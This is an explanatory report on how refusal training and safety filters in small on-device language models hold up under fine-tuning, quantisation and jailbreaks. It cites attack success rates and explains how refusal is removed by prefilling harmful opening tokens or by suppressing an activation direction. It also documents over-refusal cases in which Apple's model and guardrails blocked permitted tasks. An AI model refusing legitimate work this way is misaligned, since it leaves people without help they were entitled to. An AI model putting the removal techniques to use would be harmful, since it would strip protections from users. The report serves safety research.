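# Refusal training and safety filters in small on-device language models: what survives fine-tuning and quantisation

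## Small models on phones and laptops, and how they are made to refuse

A small language model is one compact enough to run on a phone or laptop without a server. Users receive it as a file of weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Before release, makers commonly train it to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Some products also run a safety filter, a separate program or model that checks the language model's inputs or outputs. A company that serves a model from its own data centre can fix either safeguard when it fails. Makers mostly can't do this once users have downloaded the model, because anyone with the file can train it further, compress it, or run it without the filter. How well refusal survives further training or compression depends a good deal on how the makers trained the model to refuse and how reliably it refused before anyone modified it.

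### The range in late 2026

Engineers measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters, but they have no agreed cutoff for a small model. Google's FunctionGemma is near the bottom of the range. The Decoder describes it as a local model with 270 million parameters that routes a user's commands to other apps on the phone. *MobileLLM-Flash*, a family of models designed around the speed of phone processors, comes in sizes of 350 million, 650 million and 1.4 billion parameters. A commentator quoted by VentureBeat recommends the 0.8 and 2 billion parameter versions of Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 models for phones and says any laptop can run the whole set. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the 9 and 4 billion parameter versions of Qwen3.5 scored 69% and 65% on MMMU-Pro, a test of reasoning about images, ahead of all other models under 15 billion parameters.

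Apple builds two language models into its devices. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses every weight to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion parameters but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, depending on the request. The device keeps the full set in flash, its long-term storage, and loads a portion into working memory. Most sparse models select a new group of weights for each token. Loading weights from flash is too slow for that, so Apple's model selects a group while it processes the prompt and changes the selection only periodically as it generates its response.

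Google's *Gemma 4* announcement presents a family of models for hardware ranging from Android phones to developers' workstations. The range includes E2B and E4B for phones, a 12-billion-parameter model for laptops with at least 16 GB of memory, and 26- and 31-billion-parameter models for machines with dedicated graphics processors (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop*). In July, Google added a version of E2B for the chip in its Pixel phones (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google's latest Pixel AI push keeps your data on your phone*).

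Larger models now run at home too. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for an August 2026 release, describes a model with about 30 billion parameters for agents (programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) on consumer hardware. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba released a model for local use on 4 December. It has about 3 billion active parameters and 35 billion in total, about 130 times as many as FunctionGemma.

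A small model does not necessarily run on the user's device. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta, 2026) describes Muse Ember, which is available through Meta's paid interface, so users send requests to Meta's machines and never receive the weights.

### From raw text to a habit of declining

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Apple pretrained the on-device model described in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) on about 14 trillion tokens. A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse requests.

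Models learn to refuse at a later stage of training, and there are two usual ways to teach them. One is supervised fine-tuning, or training by example, which shows the model requests paired with good replies. When a request is harmful, the good reply is a refusal. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, −log P(reply | request), which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the wanted reply. The loss is about 4.6 when that probability is 0.01 and about 0.7 when it is 0.5, so reducing the loss on a harmful request makes a refusal more likely.

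Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, with the better one labelled. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a second model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model and raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. Developers combine these methods. Meta trained Muse Glimmer on curated examples of safe behaviour, then used reinforcement learning with rewards that penalise policy breaches and favour helpful answers to legitimate requests. Apple combines supervised fine-tuning with several stages of reinforcement learning.

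Refusal training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than adding a separate part, and anyone who has the weights can change them further. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. People often do it for innocent reasons, such as teaching a model a company's house style or a medical vocabulary.

Changing billions of weights takes a lot of memory, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the common way to use less. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where the model has a weight matrix W, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 65,536 weights, or about 0.4% as many. B and A can be distributed as a separate file, called an adapter,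 which a user can attach to the model or leave off.

### Making the file fit

Makers usually store each weight in 16 bits while they train. Three billion weights at 16 bits make 48 billion bits, which is 6 GB, an awkward amount on a phone that has to keep other apps in memory. The remedy is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At 4.5 bits per weight the same model takes 13.5 billion bits, or about 1.7 GB. (The odd half bit is overhead: one common scheme stores four bits for each weight plus a shared 16-bit scale for every 32 weights.)

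The saving comes with some loss of precision. Four bits can represent 16 values. Suppose that for some group of weights those values are evenly spaced from −0.70 to 0.80. There are 15 gaps between them, so the step is 1.50 / 15 = 0.1. A weight of 0.234 is rounded to the nearest value, 0.2, which gives an error of 0.2 − 0.234 = −0.034. No weight within the range can move by more than half a step, 0.05, but almost every weight moves a little, so the result is a slightly different model.

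Real file sizes roughly match the arithmetic. The smaller quantised text model of Muse Glimmer is 16.8 GB, or about 4.8 bits per weight, excluding the 1.8 billion parameters that handle images, which come in a separate file. Meta also offers a 19.7 GB version for machines with more memory. Each such file is a build, a quantised copy made by one method at one bit width. Stegmüller reports in *Lokales KI-Modell* that the Pixel version of Gemma 4 E2B is a 3.11 GB package. The E stands for "effective", and the full count of weights is higher than two billion.

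Silicon Republic's *Meta releases compact versions of Llama 3.2 AI models* (2024) covered quantised versions of two Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, that were 56% smaller than the originals. Apple's 2025 report describes a 3-billion-parameter model quantised further, to 2 bits per weight, which allows four possible values for each weight and takes up roughly 0.75 GB before overhead. To make this workable, Apple used quantisation-aware training, which simulates the rounding during training so that the model learns weights that are less affected by it.

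Meta measured an average accuracy loss of 1.0% in the smaller build of Muse Glimmer and 0.2% in the larger, across 15 common benchmarks. A model's refusals could change while its accuracy on mathematics and coding stayed the same, and only a separate test would detect the change.

### On the device, but whose?

Open-weight models, such as Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and the Qwen models, have weights that anyone may download, run and alter. TechNode notes that the licence on Qwen4-35B-A3B permits modification and commercial use. Apple's models also run on the user's own hardware, but they are closed. Apple supplies them as part of its operating systems, and developers reach them through a programming framework.

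The line between open and closed models is blurry. Android's built-in model, Gemini Nano, runs on over 140 million devices, according to The Decoder, and Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* describes the open Gemma 4 models as the foundation of its next version. Nearly the same model can therefore exist as a public file and as a closed component of a phone. Closed models can also be adapted. The framework in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* lets app developers train LoRA adapters for Apple's on-device model. Apple still has more control over its model than Meta has over Muse Glimmer, because Apple can decide which adapters its system will load and can replace the model in an update, while Meta cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

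### Will not, cannot, may not

If someone asks a phone app for working malware and gets nothing useful back, they may not be able to tell why. The model may be able to write malware but decline, which is refusal. It may not be good enough at programming to write it. Or it may have written a reply that a safety filter in the app blocked and replaced with a polite notice.

They behave very differently once someone else has the weights. Further training can wear away a habit of declining. It cannot so cheaply supply knowledge or skill that the model never had. The filter needs no wearing away, since a person who runs the weights in another program leaves it behind. (Apple, for one, uses separate guardrail models alongside its own safety training.)

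All three appear in Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer. Meta trained the model to refuse and strongly recommends that anyone who deploys it add guardrails. However, Meta bases its argument that the release is unlikely to enable new threats on tests of ability. Muse Glimmer scored 37.0% on VCT, a test of practical virology, against 48.0% for Kimi K3, a larger open-weight model. It also scored 86.5% on the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, within three points of Kimi K3. Scoring well on such questions is far from being competent in a laboratory, but the model still contains much of the knowledge, and refusal training affects only whether the model outputs it.

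### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that it fulfils. The two need not add up to 100%. If a model receives 100 harmful requests, declines 80, fulfils 12 and gives useless answers to the other 8, its refusal rate is 80% and its attack success rate is 12%. A small model's attack success rate can be low partly because the model isn't capable enough to fulfil the requests.

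Researchers usually use a model, called a judge, to label thousands of replies as refusing or complying, or in some studies as harmful or harmless. The results depend on which judge they use. Attack success rates also depend on what a study counts as an attack. Meta's card gives Muse Glimmer an attack success rate of 28.4% on a version of AgentDojo, but that benchmark tests whether instructions planted in the material an agent reads can divert it from its user's task. This has little to do with whether the model refuses harmful requests from the user.

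Attack success rates should be reported with over-refusal rates, because a model that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. Over-refusal means declining harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck process on a computer.

### How well unaltered small models refuse

The makers of the newest models publish little data on how reliably they refuse harmful requests. Meta says it evaluated refusal in Muse Glimmer but gives no refusal rate. Apple reports "significant progress" in its models' alignment with its principles, also without a figure. Outside researchers have tested somewhat older models. *EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested three, using Llama Guard 3, an 8 billion parameter model from Meta, to judge whether each reply was harmful. The attack success rates below are for the models as released.

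| Model | StrongReject: 313 forbidden requests | WildJailbreak: 2,000 disguised requests | DAN: 1,405 jailbreak prompts found online | WildChat: 370 malicious requests from real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 4.8% | 42.8% | 8.4% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.2% | 46.7% | 13.1% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 4.8% | 32.5% | 12.2% | 40.3% |

These models nearly always refused harmful requests that were worded plainly. The 4.8% on StrongReject is 15 requests out of 313. On WildJailbreak, where requests are disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt worded to slip past refusal), the models complied between a third and almost half of the time. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the attack success rate also rose, from 0 to 4% with plain wording to 12 to 44% after Shi and colleagues applied published jailbreak methods. The WildChat column is perhaps the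 most worrying, because its requests come from ordinary people's conversations with ChatGPT, though some of those people were also using jailbreaks.

Size explains little within this table. The larger Qwen model did better than the smaller one on StrongReject and WildChat but worse on the other two benchmarks, and the gap on StrongReject is only eight requests. The two 3-billion-parameter models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, differ by more than 14 points on WildJailbreak. Differences in how the two companies trained their models seem to have mattered at least as much as parameter count. Shi and colleagues state that small models resist jailbreaks less well than large ones, citing two earlier studies, but they tested no large models themselves. Three models, all first released in 2024, are also weak evidence about how a Gemma 4 or a Qwen4 would perform.

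Shi and colleagues offer two explanations for weak refusal in small models, one of which is limited capacity. Refusal training tends to reduce a model's general ability, and a small model has less to lose, so its makers can do only a limited amount of it. Their results modestly support this. When they added more refusal training, scores on tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic fell by between 0.6 and 4 percentage points. Without a large model put through the same training, it is hard to say whether small models lose more.

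The other explanation is that ordinary refusal training is shallow. The model learns to refuse requests that look harmful without working out what they are for, so disguising a request, for example as fiction, is often enough to get an answer. This fits the gap between plain and disguised requests fairly well. Because it applies to large models too, it explains the pattern in the table better than it explains any difference by size. A small model might have more trouble learning to avoid the problem by reasoning about the request, and the experiment in *EASE* is relevant to that possibility.

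In their two-phase method, a larger model, the teacher, receives disguised harmful requests along with the relevant safety policy and writes out its reasoning and a reply. The researchers discard any harmful replies and fine-tune the small model on the rest, leaving out the policy text so that the small model has to learn the policy from the examples. Teachers of intermediate capability worked best. Very capable reasoning models produced training examples that the 1.5-billion-parameter model could not learn from, and a 7-billion-parameter teacher sometimes gave harmful answers, so the researchers chose a 14-billion-parameter teacher.

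After this first phase, the small model reasoned about every request, which is slow on a phone. In the second phase, the researchers identified the kinds of disguise that had fooled the original model. They then fine-tuned again, using written-out reasoning for requests disguised in those ways and direct replies for undisguised harmful requests and everyday ones. The trained models reasoned about roughly 80% of WildJailbreak requests and none of the general test questions. On HellaSwag, the common-sense test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's replies averaged 31 tokens, compared with 317 for a method that reasons every time.

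The attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell to 6.9%, 5.4% and 3.4% for the three models, in the order of the table. Additional ordinary refusal training had reduced it only to 23.3%, 18.5% and 12.7%. So small models can refuse much more reliably than they do when released, and lack of capacity cannot fully explain their failures. Some of the improvement is probably specific to the test, because the researchers drew the second-phase requests from WildJailbreak's own training set, and the judge that scored the results had also filtered the training data. On WildChat, which was not a source of training requests, 8 to 12% of the malicious requests still succeeded. None of the study's general tests was designed to detect over-refusal, so the study might have missed an increase in refusals of unusual but harmless questions.

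Shi and colleagues did all this by fine-tuning, using a few thousand examples in the second phase. Their main experiments test the trained model before any fine-tuning for another purpose or rounding of its weights to fit a phone.

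## Safety filters that run beside the model

A safety filter labels a language model's input, output or both as acceptable or unacceptable, and the app acts on the label. Some filters are lists of blocked words. Others are classifiers, which are small models trained only to sort text into categories. The largest are guard models, which are language models retrained to label text as safe or unsafe. As Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues point out in *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (2024), a guard model doesn't need to have the same architecture as the language model, so an app maker can use the same filter with almost any model.

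### One request through the checks

Suppose someone asks a chat app to write a text message that pretends to be from a bank and asks for a password. The app first passes the request to the filter. If the filter labels it unsafe, the app shows a stock notice without sending the request to the language model. Otherwise, the app sends the model the request along with any standing instructions from the developer. If the model refuses, the user sees the refusal. If it writes the message, the filter checks the reply, usually together with the request, and the app withholds the reply if the filter labels it unsafe.

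The output check is useful against disguised requests. A user who asks for the bank message as part of a novel might get past both the input check and the model's own refusal, but the finished text would still read like a phishing message. Apple's 2025 talk for app developers, *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, explains that output checks can catch harmful replies to prompts written to evade the input check. It compares a set of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, because something harmful gets through only where the holes in every slice line up.

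How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same harmful exchanges as the first. If each check misses one harmful exchange in ten and the misses are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both. If one guard model does both checks, its misses are probably related, and the share that gets past both would be between one in a hundred and one in ten.

### A guard model that fits on a phone

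Meta's Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 can check either the user's prompt or the model's response. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the numbers of the harm categories that apply, out of 14. To build it, Fedorov and colleagues took a 2.8 GB Llama 3.2 model, removed 4 of its 16 layers, narrowed the others, and stored the weights in 4 bits each. They cut the output layer from about 128,000 tokens to the 20 a guard needs (the two verdicts, the category numbers and a few extras). They also trained the small guard to imitate the much larger Llama Guard 3-8B.

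The filter takes up 440 MB, about a quarter of the space that a 3-billion-parameter language model needs at 4.5 bits per weight, so it is a noticeable addition on a phone. On a Motorola phone's CPU, it took up to 2.5 seconds to produce the first token and generated at least 30 tokens a second. A verdict is only a few tokens long, so most of the delay is the wait for the first token. An app that checks both the request and the reply has to wait twice.

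Fedorov and colleagues tested the guard on Meta's internal data and report its false positive rate and F1 score. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, with recall, the share of unsafe items that the guard flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high.

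| Guard model | Size | F1, English | False positives, English | False positives, French | False positives, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 0.44 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 7.2% | 13.5% |

In English, the compressed guard is slightly better than the 2.8 GB version on both measures. It does less well in other languages. In Fedorov and colleagues' results, its F1 score equals or exceeds the 2.8 GB version's in four of the eight other languages tested (Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese), though they write that it does so in five. The false positive rate rose in six of the eight, and in German it more than doubled. They recommend the 8-billion-parameter guard to developers whose hardware can run it, which rules out phones.

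A false positive rate of 8.4% can mean that most of a guard's alarms are false. If an app receives 10,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful, the guard would flag about 830 of the 9,900 harmless requests and at most 100 harmful ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. Everyday requests are probably easier to classify than the items in Meta's test, so the real rate could be much lower. Even so, a filter's mistakes mostly affect people with no harmful purpose, because they make up most of an app's users.

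Fedorov and colleagues also note that a cleverly worded request may fool the guard, because it is itself a language model. They add that some of its categories, such as defamation and elections, require up-to-date facts that a small model does not have.

### A smaller filter, and a doubtful claim about quantisation

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Dani and colleagues (2025) built a much lighter filter, a classifier with about 15 million parameters, around one seventy-fifth as many as Meta's phone guard. It reads only the prompt and decides whether a language model should answer it. They trained it on prompts from a set of 2,440 written by GPT-4o, covering 61 kinds of harm, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts for each. In testing, it classified 97.75% of prompts correctly. The average delay across three phones was about 135 milliseconds, which few users would notice.

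They also report that the filter was 94% accurate on two outside collections of prompts, presented both plainly and inside two kinds of jailbreak. All of those prompts were harmful, however, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The filter did score 100% on one of the jailbreaks, which hides the request inside layers of fiction. It may have recognised the harm or learned to block elaborate stories, and testing it on harmless stories would have shown which. The only evidence about harmless prompts comes from the GPT-4o set, where the false-positive and false-negative rates were both below 3%, but real users' questions are likely to be messier.

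Nakka and colleagues present the filter as a remedy for damage done by quantisation. They ran seven quantised models on a phone and found that some answered harmful requests without any jailbreak. In an earlier version of *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5 answered between 84% and 98% of plainly worded harmful requests, while the other four models (Gemma, Gemma-2, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.2) answered between 2% and 24%. The filter reduced the rates for the first three to between 2.5% and 12%.

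The experiment gives little reason to blame quantisation for the models' unsafe answers. All seven models were quantised, and four of them refused most of the requests. Nakka and colleagues do not report whether the other three had any refusal training, and a model that never learned to refuse will answer harmful requests at any precision. They also did not test the models before quantisation, so their results cannot separate the effect of rounding from the effect of training. Their judge counted every reply that was not a refusal as unsafe, even if it was useless. The results do show that a small filter can stop most plainly harmful prompts from reaching a model that would answer them, whether or not quantisation is the cause.

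### Apple's layers

Apple calls its filters guardrails, which its developer reference page, *SystemLanguageModel*, describes as "controls that flag sensitive content from model input and output". They cover the user's words, the developer's instructions and the model's calls to other software. For its 2026 models, Apple did safety training in many languages and used guardrail models specific to each language. It also had native speakers refine its red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Separate filters are a reasonable choice, given how unevenly Meta's guard performs across languages.

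Apple also expects developers to add their own safeguards. It trains the model to prioritise a developer's instructions over a user's prompt, so it advises developers to put safety guidance in the instructions and never to include users' text there. An app can also limit users to a fixed menu of prompts, which removes most of the risk but also most of the flexibility.

Developers can relax the guardrails only for transforming existing text, such as summarising a news article. An Apple employee recommended this setting in the developer forum thread *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, but warned that the model might still refuse. The maker of a news app reported frequent refusals in another thread, *Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*. The developer said the guardrail errors had stopped, but the model itself now declined to summarise political stories,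 and sometimes rumours about Apple products.

When a guardrail blocks a request, it produces an error that the app can detect, but a refusal from the model may arrive as an ordinary sentence. Apple's staff replied in the same thread that an app can reliably catch refusals only when it asks for structured output, a reply in a fixed format with named fields. But the relaxed setting works only for plain text, as another developer explains in *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*. A developer who relaxes the guardrails therefore can't reliably tell a refusal from an answer. Apple's staff also warned against relying on the model's stated reasons for refusing, since it generates them like any other text.

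### What developers complain about

The sports app in that thread answers questions about snooker. Its requests failed whenever a user asked about the professional player Judd Trump, presumably because of his surname. Other complaints in *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?* concern news stories in which somebody dies and advice on purifying water at a campsite. In one test release, the guardrails blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed the same question about the fictional Gondor. The next release fixed this. Apple's staff acknowledged the false positives, apologised and asked for examples.

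*Improved Guardrails Error Handling* describes a more serious case, in an app that prompts people to talk through their reasons for wanting to use social media. The app used the model to check whether a user seemed to be in deep distress, so that it could show crisis resources. The guardrails often blocked this check, probably because messages from people in distress contain the kind of language the guardrails screen for. The app then received no answer and could not offer help.

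Refusals can also come from the model itself. In a thread that begins *Foundation Models*, the maker of a health app reports that the model summarised users' own glucose and menstrual cycle data on version 26 of Apple's phone software, but refused every such request on a test release of version 27. Relaxing the guardrails made no difference, because the filters weren't causing the refusals.

These complaints come from people annoyed enough to post, and many are about unfinished software, so they can't be used to calculate an over-refusal rate. One camper estimated that more than half of all prompts failed, but measuring the rate would require a test on a fixed set of harmless requests, and Apple has not published one for its guardrails. The complaints do show that both the filter and the model's trained habit of refusing can cause over-refusal, and that fixing one may only reveal refusals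 caused by the other.

Apple controls the guardrails that app developers rely on in FoundationModels. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* reports that an app already on sale began to fail around the release of version 26.5, on requests that had worked a couple of weeks earlier. Apple lists new versions of the model for 26.4 and 27.0 but none for 26.5. That would fit a change to the guardrails alone, although one developer's report can't rule out other causes.

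### The end of adapters

Apple let developers train LoRA adapters that work only with version 26 of its systems. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* describes the toolkit for making these adapters, which are about 160 MB each and can teach the model a specialised task, a house style or a policy. Members of Apple's developer programme who accepted its terms could download the toolkit. It included a copy of the model, so they could train and test adapters on their own machines. They needed Apple's permission only to deploy an adapter in an app. Apple told them to test each adapter for safety.

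Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so developers had to train a new one whenever Apple updated the model. In *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a developer asked about a toolkit for version 27, and Apple's staff answered that the company was no longer supporting adapters. In *Download link broken for Foundation Models Adaptor Training Toolkit*, they called the toolkit deprecated and suggested a new framework, Core AI, for further customisation. Apple gave no reason in any of these places. Safety or the burden of retraining might have played a part, but nothing Apple wrote favours one explanation over the other.

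### Google's advice to app makers

Google publishes its own guard models under the name ShieldGemma. In tests by Nakka and colleagues, ShieldGemma blocked more harmful prompts than any other filter, 98% of those in one collection and 95% of those in the other. However, it ran on a server, and the guard models in that comparison had at least 7 billion parameters, too many to run alongside a language model on most phones.

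Google strongly recommends that developers of generative apps use safety classifiers. It warns that these will flag some harmless text and miss some harmful text, and that an app needs something to show when a filter blocks the reply. Developers building on the open Gemma 4 weights can ignore this advice, but Apple's guardrails are on by default for every app that uses its built-in model.

### Who can switch the filter off

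A filter protects people only while whoever controls the software keeps it running. On a closed system, the vendor has that control. Apple decides what its guardrails block, which uses may relax them and when they change, and app makers and phone owners have little say. Anyone who runs an open-weight model in software of their own choosing can turn the filter off. Nakka and colleagues, for example, built a switch into their test app so they could compare results with the filter on and off.

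Most people who build with these models don't want to remove the filter. A company making a homework helper for children wants harmful answers blocked, and the children won't modify the app to get around it. In such cases, filters have an advantage over refusal training. If the company accidentally weakens its model's refusals by fine-tuning it on homework questions, the filter still works, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change the filter. A filter from another source would also stop many of the harmful prompts in the attack Nakka and colleagues considered, where an attacker publishes a doctored model that misbehaves once quantised and people download it without knowing.

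In all of these cases, the app maker or user wants the protection. A filter beside an open-weight model would at most briefly delay someone who wants the harmful answer. When a developer argues that a model is safe to release because filters are available for it, the argument applies to accidents and casual misuse inside other people's apps, but it should carry almost no weight for deliberate misuse by someone who has the model file.

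Filters on closed systems also have limited reach. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a developer whose journal entry about a violent crime against a friend had triggered the guardrails considered sending such text to a downloaded model instead. Apple's *What's new in iOS 27* announces that developers can now use the same framework with any language model whose provider follows Apple's protocol, which should make switching easier. Apple's documentation presents the guardrails as a setting of its own model. If they block too many harmless requests, developers have a reason to move those requests to models that Apple does not filter, where the main safeguard may be any refusal training in the weights.

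## Where refusal sits in the weights

Unlike a safety filter, trained refusal sits in the same weights as the model's knowledge, but removing it mostly doesn't damage that knowledge. Three findings from 2024 help to explain why. Refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, on one direction in the model's internal activity, and on a small share of the weights. Later work has qualified all three findings.

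### The first few tokens

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply can open only by refusing or by complying, and that refusing scores 2.0 higher. The probability of refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(−2.0)), or 88%. If fine-tuning or rounding shifts the difference by 2.5 in favour of complying, refusing scores 0.5 lower and its probability falls to 1 / (1 + e^(0.5)), or 38%. This calculation doesn't involve the model's knowledge. If the model tends to continue the way it started, a shift in the opening scores is enough to change the whole reply.

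Even a model with no refusal training seldom gives a harmful answer when its reply begins with a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and to the pretrained models behind them. The Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The pretrained models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the instructions. When the researchers started each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and had the pretrained models write the rest, those shares fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Other refusing phrases worked less well, and with one of them the pretrained Llama model still gave harmful answers 16.4% of the time. Models learn this pattern from ordinary text, where sentences that begin with an apology seldom go on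 to give harmful instructions.

So refusal training could have most of its effect by changing only how replies begin. To test this, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to each chat model and its pretrained counterpart and compared their predictions token by token. They used KL divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

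Llama-2-7B-Chat largely stopped refusing once the reply was past its opening, as expected if refusal is shallow. It produced harmful content close to 0% of the time with no tokens supplied, 42.1% of the time when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and 57.0% of the time with 40 tokens. But about four in ten replies were still harmless after 40 tokens, so even in this model refusal doesn't depend only on the opening.

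The training loss helps to explain the shallowness, because it is summed over the tokens of the wanted reply. After "I cannot", a pretrained model already gives a fairly high probability to a refusing continuation, so the later tokens contribute little loss and training does little to change the model's predictions for them. The training examples don't correct this, because people rarely write a reply that starts to comply and then stops. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever gets far enough into a harmful answer to be penalised for it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) turns part of this argument into a theorem, in which training changes the early tokens and leaves later predictions close to the pretrained model's. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the shallowness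 to a training signal that fades along the reply.

Different training can make refusal deeper. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-2 chat model on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. The attack success rate fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the reply already began with 5 harmful tokens, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when it began with 40. Deliberate retraining could still undo the refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens much more strongly than the standard form. Its measure of suppression between positions 20 and 100 of the reply rose from 3.3 to 9.0, averaged over three models. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and their divergence from the original model stayed high throughout replies to harmful requests and low on general ones. Shallow refusal therefore results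 from common training methods, and a newer small model may have less of it than Llama-2 did.

A model's internal response to harm also lasts longer than its tendency to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that, partway through harmful replies, models' internal states separated harmful text from harmless text more clearly as the reply grew longer. This signal was faint in the tokens the model was writing, but clear when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and measured there. The shallowness therefore lies partly in the connection between detecting harm and refusing.

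### A direction in the activations

For each token it processes, every layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations. The list has 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the difference between two points is a direction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, defined the refusal direction r as a difference between two averages:

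r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

The projection of an activation x onto r shows how far x lies along that direction. It equals (x · r) / |r|, where x · r is the sum of the entry-by-entry products and |r| is the length of r. As an example with two numbers instead of thousands, let the harmful average be (4, 5) and the harmless average (1, 1). Then r is (3, 4), with length 5. A new request with activation (2, 3) has a projection of (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.6. The harmful average projects to 6.4 and the harmless one to 1.4, so the new request lies slightly nearer the harmless side.

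Arditi and colleagues studied 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, suppressing the refusal direction largely removed refusal of harmful requests, and strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Together, the two results show that the direction affects whether the model refuses, which makes them much stronger evidence than a correlation.

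The same experiments are the best evidence here that a model can lose refusal and keep its knowledge. With the direction suppressed, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, against 79.9% before. Gemma 7B scored 51.8% against 51.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the two models lost 0.4 and 0.7 points. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, where scores fell consistently, by between 1.0 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Some of its questions concern conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects that models learn to refuse, so a change there is less surprising.

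Arditi and colleagues call their paper "more of an existence proof" than a careful study of how to find the direction. They also say they don't know what the direction represents, and that it might be harm or danger rather than refusal. Some of their results suggest that it isn't the only thing supporting refusal. With the direction suppressed, Llama-2 7B fulfilled 79.9% of harmful test requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with its default one, which includes safety guidelines. Qwen 7B fulfilled between 74% and 80% in both cases.

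In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for further directions that remove refusal when suppressed and cause it when strengthened. They found cones of them, where a cone is the set of all directions made by mixing a few basic ones in positive amounts. The cones had up to five dimensions in models that included Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, but the effect weakened as dimensions were added, and weakened faster in the smaller Qwen models. This could be because smaller models have shorter lists of activations and so less room for separate directions.

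Five directions at right angles to one another could still be part of the same mechanism, since later layers mix them together. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for, and found, several directions where suppressing one barely changed how strongly the others appeared in the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects of suppressing them added up. Refusal seems to have more than one partly independent mechanism, and the difference between averages identifies a prominent one.

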